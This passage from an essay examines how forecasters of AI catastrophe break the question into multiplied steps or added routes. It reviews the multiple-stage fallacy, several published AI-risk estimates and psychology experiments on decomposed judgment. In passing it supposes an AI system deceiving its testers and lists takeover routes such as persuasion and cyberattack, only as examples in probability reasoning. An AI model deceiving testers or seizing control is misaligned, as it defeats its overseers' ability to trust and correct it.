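The number of stages mattered too. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, a critic calls Silver's choice of six arbitrary and faults him for treating the stages as independent. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6.25% chance and seven would have given him 0.8%. NECSI's *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking* adds that every candidate faces difficulties. If each of the roughly sixteen candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to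 only 25%, although the party was almost certain to nominate one of them. Forecasters of AI risk can't use this check to catch a chain that gives too low a probability, because they have no set of rival candidates whose chances should add up to about 100%.

The stages may not be the only reason Silver's forecast for Trump was too low. Silver admitted that his early figures were "subjective odds" and not the output of a statistical model. Wang (2016) argues in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver relied too heavily on political science instead. If so, Silver might have given a similarly low figure without any stages.

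Yudkowsky called Silver's error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares later accused Carlsmith of the same fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post that defends the method, quotes the three causes Yudkowsky gave. He said that forecasters fail to update on the earlier steps, avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and forget routes that skip some of the steps. Each cause has a counterpart that can make a forecast based on a list of routes too high.

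### Failing to update on earlier steps

Suppose a jar holds beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. Someone draws ten beans. A forecaster who multiplies a 1/3 chance of blue for each draw gets about 1 in 59,000 for ten blue beans. The right answer is 1/3. If the first bean is blue, all the others must be too, so the conditional probability of blue on every later draw is 1.

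With the same jar, a forecaster who lists routes can make the opposite error. Suppose the question is whether at least one of the ten beans will be blue, and the forecaster treats each draw as an independent route with a 1/3 chance. The forecaster then calculates that every route fails with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, and puts the chance of a blue bean at 98%, although the right answer is still 1/3.

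The steps in a forecast of AI risk may have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks that pessimists and optimists about AI are equally likely to be right. If the pessimists are right, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of following from the one before. If the optimists are right, each has a 20% chance. The average for any one step is 55%, and multiplying six of those together gives a risk of 2.8%. But the forecaster's beliefs imply a risk of about 27%, almost all of it from the 50% chance that the pessimists are right multiplied by the 53% chance of catastrophe if they are. To get 27% from the chain, the forecaster must raise the probability from 55% for the first step to 77%, 87%, 89% and then about 90% for the last two, because each step that happens is evidence that the pessimists are right.

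The estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers hint at common causes of this kind. When the estimates are converted to log odds, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. If each correlation were a separate coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time. Reviewers who expected alignment to be difficult, for example, also tended to expect disempowerment once the earlier steps had happened. Someone who expects sudden jumps in what AI systems can do has a reason to believe both.

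That 0.4% deserves almost no weight. All the correlations come from the same dozen or so people, so they aren't independent. The calculation leaves out the second anonymous reviewer, and it fills gaps in Soares's figures by splitting one number evenly across several premises. A calculation that had found no pattern would probably have gone unpublished. The correlations also show only that people differ in their general outlook, not whether any one reviewer updated too little.

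A forecaster who has thought of every common cause may still update too little. A trader who loses three bets in a row against the market, each on an unrelated company, will hesitate before a fourth, even if the reasons for it have nothing to do with the first three. The losses suggest that other traders know something this one doesn't. Likewise, a sceptic about AI who assumes that the first three steps have happened must also assume that the people who predicted them were right three times. The sceptic should then give more weight to their view of the fourth step, even without understanding their reasons.

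*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends its writer's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing a body after death in the hope that future technology will revive the person, would work. Yudkowsky had cited this estimate as an especially bad case of the fallacy. The paper replies that each probability was already conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, simulating a frozen person's brain might be too expensive, but the estimate gave that obstacle a low probability because a society able to attempt it would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. The paper concedes that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and counts this as a reason to trust such forecasts less.

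### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

Forecasters who condition on the earlier steps correctly can still make the error that worried Carlsmith and Lifland, which is avoiding very high probabilities. They may say 85% when they should say 95%, especially if they have read that events others call 90% certain often fail to happen. The same caution may lead someone to call a route 5% likely when the true figure is 2%. The table shows the totals, assuming that the routes are independent.

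| Number of components | Chain, each step 95% | Chain, each step 85% | Routes, each 2% | Routes, each 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Estimating a step at 85% when its true probability is 95% multiplies the forecast by about 0.89. If every step is underestimated this much, the product is 72% of its true value for a chain of three steps, but only 33% for a chain of ten. Someone who divides a question into enough steps can therefore get a low forecast from people who think they are being careful. If an event is 90% likely and is split into 24 equally probable steps, each step needs a probability of 99.6% for the product to be correct. Estimating each step at 95% gives a product of 29%.

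Ten routes at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, and ten routes at 5% each give 40%. A ten-step chain at 95% per step is the same calculation as ten routes at 5%, as in Lifland's example of ten developers. The chance of avoiding all ten dangers is 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the forecaster gives each danger 15% instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 80%. Soares could therefore get a high risk from moderate-looking probabilities by treating survival as a chain of steps.

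*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* includes a real example of a list growing too large. The first version of the cryonics estimate had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which the writer later corrected. Laboratory experiments have found a related effect, called *unpacking*, in which listing the parts of an event tends to raise the probability people give it.

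Caution can raise a chain's forecast instead of lowering it, because it leads forecasters to overstate small probabilities. If three steps each have a 5% chance and the forecaster gives each 15%, the product is 27 times too high. Caution lowers a chain's forecast when it makes the forecaster understate the steps, and raises a list's forecast when it makes the forecaster overstate the routes.

### Omitted routes

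If the outcome can happen without one of the steps, a chain's product is only a lower bound on its probability, as Carlsmith acknowledged about his own premises. His chain counts only one of the 32 true-or-false combinations of his first five premises, the one in which all five are true. Most of the other 31 would add little probability. For example, AI systems can't take control if nobody can build them.

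The lower the probability a chain gives, the more an omitted route can matter. Suppose a chain gives 5%, and the outcome also happens in 5% of the futures where at least one step fails. Those futures make up 95% of all futures, so they add 4.75 percentage points and nearly double the risk. Carlsmith's allowance of a point or two for such cases implies that catastrophe happens in only 1% or 2% of the futures where a step fails.

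Not every chain omits important routes. Yudkowsky didn't think omitted routes played a critical part in Silver's forecast. The cryonics writer saw only one main path to revival, and put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself, without scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1%.

Omitting a route lowers the forecast from a list as well as from a chain. A list gives too high a forecast when the forecaster forgets a condition that all the routes need. Suppose a powerful AI system, once built, has five independent ways to take control, each with a 10% chance. Together they give 41%. If there is only a 50% chance that anybody builds the system, the correct figure is about 20%, but a forecaster who pictured each route vividly may have assumed the system would exist.

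### Why some forecasters still multiply

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. The dispute is about whether people can estimate those probabilities well enough. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, and advises against using the method at all. Carlsmith, defending his report, replied that estimating a claim's probability without breaking it into steps can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true.

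A forecaster who sees a border clash may immediately think of a major war. Asking how likely the clash is to lead to a wider battle, and the battle to a declaration of war, may justifiably lower the estimate. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* makes a similar point about plans, where thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about how a project will go.

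The same post describes businesses that estimate how many potential customers will buy something. They multiply the shares who pass each step, and the writer reports that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many of the people who passed the first three steps also pass the fourth, so it gets a conditional figure without anyone having to imagine anything or worry about sounding overconfident. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such counts.

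Neither side has much evidence about how often chains of steps lead to misleading forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Silver's forecast and the cryonics estimate, and the cryonics writer replied with a general impression of business forecasts and asked for more examples.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much longer chain than Carlsmith's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this *transformative AGI*. They interpret human cost as $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of training costs, and require the systems to be in use on a large scale by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive for most work would not count.

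| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product | Later events that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% | AI masters tasks that were unsolved in 2023, such as driving reliably |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | AI learns new jobs without years of trial and error |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Capable systems need less computation, or chips become much more efficient |
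| People build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | Robots do ordinary manual work at low cost |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | Companies build many more chip factories and power plants |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Governments pass laws that slow development |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | Advanced AI warns people to slow down |
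| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | China invades Taiwan, where factories make most AI chips |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | An engineered virus spreads |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | Investment collapses |

Progress in AI software since 2023 mainly affects the first two steps, but even if both were certain, the other eight would multiply to only 1.7%. If running costs were also certain to fall far enough, the remaining seven would multiply to 10.4%. News about running costs therefore matters more to this forecast than news about what AI can do.

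The 16% for running costs comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect it to improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. Hardware would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so an AGI would probably have to use far less computation than a brain does. They give this step 16%, rather than something close to zero, because they allow a wide range for how much computation an AGI would need.

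They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they check their work for omitted routes and for estimates that ignore the earlier steps. To avoid omitting routes, they keep the steps general, so that no step assumes a particular algorithm. They also point out that their conditional estimates differ from their unconditional ones and are sometimes lower. A world close to AGI would build chip factories faster, but it would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war, since countries about to lose their markets and military power might lash out.

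They don't check for reluctance to give extreme probabilities, and their method may even encourage it, since one of their two principles for forecasting technology is to avoid extreme confidence unless there are good arguments for it. Applying that principle separately to ten steps can produce a very confident total. They say that reaching 10% would require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". The geometric mean would have to be about 79% per step, compared with about 58% in their forecast. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%, which requires a geometric mean of between 79% and 92% per step.

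The five possible derailments show how much shading could matter. They form a list of routes to failure inside the chain, with a combined 62% chance of derailing progress. If each had a 95% chance of not derailing progress, the overall forecast would only double, to 0.8%. The low forecast therefore depends mostly on the five technical steps, and above all on running costs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that 0.4% is much lower than they would have guessed by intuition, and that they held a different view until recently. The chain may have shown them requirements they had overlooked, or a reluctance to assign probabilities as high as 90% may have compounded over ten steps. Their numbers fit both explanations.

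### Sampling the components

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises. This version assumes that somebody invents AGI and adds a step to exclude cases where people deliberately direct AGI to cause a catastrophe. The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. This is lower than the 23.2% average when respondents estimated the whole risk directly.

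Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. Bates took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans see no alien civilisations. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. The geometric mean of all 5,000 was 1.6%, which Bates gave as the headline estimate.

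A two-step chain shows where the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from. Suppose half the respondents say 10% for each step and the other half say 90%. Picking an answer at random for each step gives four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, 50% by 50%. Their geometric mean is only 9%, because one low answer makes a product low even when the other answer is high.

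Independent sampling does not change the ordinary average, so Bates's low figure of 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean. If each simulated risk is equally likely to be the right one, the law of total probability requires the ordinary average. Bates conceded that the average and the median were both higher, that people could dispute whether 1.6% represented fair betting odds, and that the spread of the results mattered more. Studying the spread made sense in the paper on aliens, where the question was whether any civilisations exist and an average number of them can mislead. But each simulation in Bates's model already produces the probability of the outcome being forecast.

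The sampling also separates answers given by the same respondent. In the earlier example, pessimists give every one of six steps 90% and optimists give every step 20%. If half the respondents are pessimists, multiplying each respondent's own answers gives an average of about 27%. Mixing answers from different respondents at random lowers that average to 2.8%. Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when the parameters are correlated.

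To test whether the number of steps mattered, Bates merged some of them and ran the simulation with four. Fewer of the results were extremely low, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This shows that regrouping existing answers makes little difference to that average, but not what respondents would have said if they had been asked about four steps instead of six.

Critics of the essay objected that the same treatment of a route model would skew the result the other way. Suppose the 42 respondents had given the same percentages as their chances of *avoiding* six separate routes to catastrophe. The same sampling would then put the geometric mean of humanity's chance of survival at 1.6%, and a headline written in the same way would put the risk at 98.4%. The critics thought this figure would be just as misleading.

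Bates agreed that the essay took the structure of the model as fixed, but replied that a model with more routes wouldn't necessarily raise this risk. Some of the routes might make it easier for people to misuse AI deliberately, for example, which the survey counted separately. Bates had also searched for other models to sample from, and found Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews with their own probabilities for it, but no route model with probabilities.

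## What have experiments found when people forecast a question in parts?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people respond to questions that are already divided into parts. In a typical experiment, two similar groups see the same question divided in different ways. If the people in them are coherent, both groups should give about the same answer, so researchers can detect an inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

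### Missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways a system could fail, which starts with the failure and branches into its main causes, then into the causes of each. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) shows a tree for a salt mine that stores nuclear waste, where radioactive material might escape through a volcanic eruption, a meteorite impact or groundwater. Engineers need such trees for hazards that are too new to have a record, but people still have to judge which branches to include and how much each one matters.

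In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice branches missing from a tree of reasons a car won't start. The full tree had six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree. Others saw a tree with only three of the named causes, and a warning that these probably didn't cover every possibility. Both groups estimated how many of 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start were due to each branch.

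| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
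| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Coherent figure for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The starting system, ignition and mischief account for 39 of every 100 delays in the full tree. Students who saw a shortened tree without those branches should have added all 39 to "all other problems", but they added about 6 and spread the rest over the battery, fuel system and engine. Students who saw the other shortened tree should have added 53, but they added 15.

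A follow-up experiment found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. The second result matters more for forecasts of catastrophe because it concerns the total probability of failure. In the main experiment, the missing branches affected only how people divided 100 failures that had already happened among the possible causes.

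Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics' figure for "all other problems" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, but should have risen to 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. The comparison is rough, however, because there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

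Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the shortfall. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind (*availability*), and a list brings the causes on it to mind. The categories may also be ambiguous. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a faulty starter motor as an engine problem. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three explanations and found that availability contributed to the shortfall and ambiguity added to it.

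These results suggest that forecasters of AI catastrophe will put too little probability on the residual branch. The students gave "all other problems" about a third of what it should have had, and the mechanics about half. Those fractions can't be used to correct forecasts of AI risk, because the size of the error depends on how much the tree leaves out. Unlike Fischhoff and colleagues, who removed the branches themselves, forecasters of AI risk don't know which routes to catastrophe are missing.

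Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding more detail to the trees had little effect, but splitting one branch into two made people give that cause more weight.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such effects by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from natural causes" and "death from cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but people may judge them differently. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the theory gives the judged probability of A as:

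P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the *support* for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to the person who reads that description of it. If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality covers unpacking, which means mentioning the parts of an event in its description. Unpacking leaves the event's support the same or raises it, because people consider possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. The second inequality covers judging each part separately, which can raise the total support further.

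In Tversky and Koehler's best-known example, one group gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other participants gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes. These three categories cover all natural causes, so their probabilities should add up to 58%, but they add up to 73%.

The higher figure is closer to the truth. In the American death statistics that Slovic and colleagues used, disease caused about 1.74 million deaths a year, while accidents, homicide and suicide together caused about 156,000, so natural causes made up about 92% of the total. Judging the parts separately made people's answers incoherent, but it also reminded them of diseases they had neglected. Finding that two estimates conflict doesn't establish which one is worse.

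Under the formula, a forecast also depends on which side of the question the forecaster unpacks. Suppose catastrophe has a support of 10 and a good outcome has 90, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If describing four routes to catastrophe doubles its support to 20, the probability rises to 20 / 110, or about 18%. If describing the ways things could go well then doubles the support for a good outcome to 180, the probability falls back to 20 / 200, or 10%. A report that describes only the routes to catastrophe could therefore raise a reader's estimate without giving any new evidence, and one that describes only the safeguards could lower it in the same way.

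Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two hypotheses, the probabilities people give them add up to 100%. This limits what Carlsmith could learn by rewording his premises positively, since the two possibilities stayed the same. The theory predicts that the probabilities change when someone lists more of the ways one of the possibilities could come true.

They also found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities. A forecaster might do better to ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe than to ask for its probability. Evidence that fits several of the possibilities increases the excess. For example, news that an AI system had deceived its testers might make takeover by persuasion, takeover by cyberattack and a gradual handover of control all seem more likely. If the forecaster has defined these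 as exclusive routes and judges each one separately, they may count the same news three times.

Some psychologists prefer a simpler explanation, in which people make random errors when they convert evidence into probabilities. Errors tend to raise a very small probability, since they can't lower it much, so an event split into many small parts will seem more likely than the same event judged as a whole.

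### Drift towards equal shares

Changing the number of categories can also change a forecast even when the description of the event barely changes. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with questions such as how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of next week. Asking for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, while asking for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. A person who knows nothing about the weather might answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second.

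An *ignorance prior* is the equal probability that someone would give each possibility without other information. Relying on it can make answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities, an inconsistency psychologists call *partition dependence*. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans recruited online.

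| Original study | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests many | Ding and Feldman's replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: events about which people knew almost nothing | 19% of 41 people gave the equal share for many possibilities | 49% of 53 people gave it | Effect in two of three questions |
| 1b: an event covering several of the many possibilities, so that its equal share is above 1/2 | Average answer 61% (22 people) | Average answer 72% (20 people) | Effect found |
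| 3: whether a job candidate succeeds, after reading part of a recommendation letter | Median answer 40% (32 people) | Median answer 23% (41 people) | Effect found |
| 4: whether to take the riskier of two bets | 23% of 74 people took it | 11% of 70 people took it | No consistent effect |

In Study 1b, people moved towards the equal share even when this raised their estimate of the event's probability, so wording that suggests more possibilities doesn't lower every answer. Study 3 is closest to real forecasting because the participants had some relevant information, and they still gave very different answers.

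Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in 2003. The original evidence on bets was also limited, since the percentages amount to about 17 people in one group and 8 in the other. A question's wording therefore seems to change the probabilities people give more reliably than it changes what they do.

Probabilities for AI risk normally come from more careful procedures than asking a single question. A decision analyst might divide the possibilities into categories that don't overlap and together cover everything, then ask an expert to judge each one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found partition dependence with this kind of procedure too. They suggest that people start by giving each category an equal probability and adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, people who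 knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops a method for reducing the bias. It models a judgment as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 4% chance of AI catastrophe, but the prior gets 10% of the weight. The table shows how the judged probability depends on the categories.

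| Categories in the question | Equal share for catastrophe | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe, four kinds of good outcome | 20% | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 8.6% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one kind of good outcome | 80% | 11.6% |

The last figure is twice the first, although the forecaster's evidence is the same and equal shares have only a tenth of the weight. The bias matters most for rare events, because a few percentage points can be larger than the forecaster's entire considered estimate.

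Partition dependence could also explain why forecasts made by multiplying a chain of steps tend to be low. Each step is a yes-or-no question, so splitting the probability equally gives each answer 1/2. A forecaster who knew nothing and did this would put the risk at 50% when judging catastrophe whole, 12.5% with a chain of three steps, and 1.6% with a chain of six. If survival required three steps instead, the same method would put the risk at 87.5%. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each of six stages, which is close to what someone who knew nothing about politics would have given. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates changed much less than this when they changed the number of steps, which suggests that they were drawing on views about AI or remembering their earlier totals.

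### Judging the whole

When a chain of steps gives a lower probability than a direct estimate, the direct estimate may be the one that is wrong. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) found that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen when they judge the series as a whole. She asked people whether they would rather bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though their chance of success is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

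They also underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen. Most people preferred the same single draw to seven tries at drawing at least one red marble from a bag in which 10% were red. The chance of at least one red in seven tries is about 52%. A common explanation is that people start from the 90% or 10% in the question and don't adjust enough for the seven draws.

Bar-Hillel's result is compatible with the claim that multiplying estimates for a chain of steps gives too low a probability. Her participants judged the seven draws together, and a person could overestimate the probability of the whole sequence while underestimating that of each step. The gap between Kokotajlo's stated total and the product of his premises could therefore come from an error in either number.

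Unlike forecasters of AI risk, Bar-Hillel's participants knew each probability exactly, and each marble draw was independent. Someone who directly estimates the chance of AI takeover may be judging whether the general case for worry is convincing, rather than thinking through a series of steps. The experiment therefore shows that intuition about the probability of a whole series of events can be wrong, but it can't show how much Kokotajlo or anyone else overestimated the risk.

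Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that forecasters are too reluctant to give extreme probabilities. In a test that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common, and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to 1, they were right 90% of the time. Thirty per cent gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was more common. Forty other people took the test after a 20-minute lecture on probability that included advice on avoiding overconfidence. They gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and were right on 83% of those.

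If a forecaster gives each of five steps odds of 100 to 1 in favour, the probability that all five happen is 95%. If statements made with that confidence are true only 73% of the time, it is 21%. The caution that Yudkowsky and Lifland criticise is therefore a response to a real error. But questions about causes of death have misleading answers that come easily to mind, and the people in the experiment weren't trained forecasters. Experienced forecasters who know about overconfidence may have already corrected for it, or corrected too far.

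Turning a question around can also change the answer in ways that are hard to predict. Slovic and colleagues tabulate an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. The actual rate for heart attacks was 16,250 deaths per 100,000 people affected. People who estimated this rate directly gave a geometric mean of 13,011. People who were told how many had heart attacks and estimated how many died gave answers equivalent to a rate of 3,666.

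The other two groups estimated survival. People who were told how many had died and estimated how many survived gave answers equivalent to 27,477 deaths per 100,000. People who estimated the number of survivors for each death gave answers equivalent to only 131. Asking about survival raised the implied death rate in one group and greatly lowered it in the other. Soares's advice to ask what survival requires may help forecasters notice things they had missed, but these answers are no reason to expect it to move estimates of AI risk in the right direction.

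### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), an early test on questions with known answers, J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon randomly divided 151 people into two groups of similar size. One group answered the questions directly, while the other answered smaller questions and the researchers combined the results. The combined answers were more accurate, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

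MacGregor and Armstrong later tested their condition that the whole question should be hard to estimate. In experiments with ten problems and 280 people, splitting a problem improved estimates when the answer was an extreme number that people were very uncertain about, but often made them worse for other problems. MacGregor's 2001 review of the method likewise recommended it mainly when uncertainty is high.

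These studies dealt with quantities, such as how many units of a product people use in a year. A guess at such a quantity can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so even rough figures for its parts can improve it. A probability must lie between 0 and 100%, and someone who knows little about an event can often sensibly answer 50%. Multiplying several rough probabilities may then add errors without correcting a large one.

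Michael Lawrence and colleagues reviewed research on forecasting by judgment in 2006 and were surprised that so few studies had compared the accuracy of decomposed forecasts with that of whole ones. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) quotes the review's main examples. Edmundson (1990) found that people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found that when several special events had disturbed a series at once, forecasters did better if they estimated the effect of each event separately.

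Lawrence and colleagues say that many other methods rested on "an act of faith" that smaller judgments are better, or on the fact that showing the parts makes a forecast easier to defend. They also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning (1993) that splitting can reduce accuracy, because the smaller judgments may be less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, and making many of them can tire people out.

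Some of the components in forecasts of AI risk may well be harder to judge than the whole. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, for example, starts from a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, a situation few people have practised thinking about. People may find it easier to say how dangerous AI seems overall, although a familiar impression isn't necessarily accurate.

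niplav objected that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is very different from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, and found the evidence for such chains quite weak. A direct test would be cheap. niplav estimated that four forecasters, spending 20 minutes on each question, could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some of them by dividing the question and some by a control method.

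### Language models as forecasters

niplav tested a language model instead of people. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after April 2023. In one prompt, niplav asked only for a probability. In the other, niplav asked the model to list factors that together were necessary and sufficient for the answer to be "yes", estimate each one's probability given the earlier factors, and multiply these probabilities.

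niplav had predicted, with 75% confidence, that the direct forecasts would be more accurate. Instead, the chains did better, with an average log score of −0.206 against −0.439. A log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 64% when it answered directly and 81% when it used a chain (taking geometric means).

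One weakness of the comparison is that the direct prompt forbade any explanation, so GPT-4 could reason in writing only when it divided the question. niplav thought this extra reasoning produced the benefit and outweighed a tendency for chains to push probabilities towards zero. niplav also guessed, with 55% confidence, that simply telling the model to think step by step would beat a chain.

The scores may also reward that tendency. If most of the questions resolved "no", a method that gave lower probabilities would score better even if it had no more insight. For example, when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% scores −0.357 and a forecast of 10% scores −0.105. Comparing the forecasts for questions that resolved "yes" with those for questions that resolved "no" would show whether the chains gave higher probabilities to the events that happened. GPT-4 is also more than three years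 old, and today's models often reason at length before they answer, even without instructions to split the question.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether language models can find the parts of a question that matter. It defines a *crux* as a smaller question that a model's forecasts disagree about and whose answer could change the conclusion. Models named their cruxes in advance, much as a forecaster might choose components before making a forecast. The researchers then compared these with the cruxes on which the models' forecasts actually differed.

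One experiment used 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 forecasts for each, and 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts for each. All the forecasts were made in February and March 2026, before the results were known. The cruxes predicted by models matched the actual disagreements less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the two sets together at random. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

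Missing information can't fully explain the mismatch. In the Metaculus test, the model that named the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. But in the basketball test, the model had all the scouting reports that the forecasts used and still failed to predict where the forecasts would differ. Giving the model one finished forecast helped, but it missed many of the cruxes that the researchers found by comparing several.

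This experiment measured disagreement, not accuracy, and a factor can be essential to a forecast without being a crux. For example, if every forecast assumes that an airline has enough cash, the airline's cash doesn't explain why the forecasts differ, but it may be the main reason they all give bankruptcy a low probability. A component that a model names in advance may therefore be important even if it doesn't match any disagreement.

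CruxBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that the same paper describes, instead scores a crux by how much its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random. On both tests, models were poor at predicting which smaller questions would matter. People may be better at it, but a forecaster who publishes six components before trying any others hasn't shown that these are the ones the answer depends on.

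### From car engines to AI catastrophe

The experiments on coherence apply to AI catastrophe more directly than those on accuracy, because a researcher can compare two groups of forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Partition dependence and the neglect of missing branches both shrink as people learn more about a subject. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so forecasters of AI risk may resemble the students more than the mechanics, even if they know a lot about how AI systems work.

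Students in experiments, however, spend a few minutes on a question that doesn't matter much to them, while Carlsmith spent far longer on his report, wrote down his reasons and tried several versions of the argument. Fox and Clemen found the bias in experts too, so training doesn't remove it, but their studies don't measure how much would remain after work like Carlsmith's.

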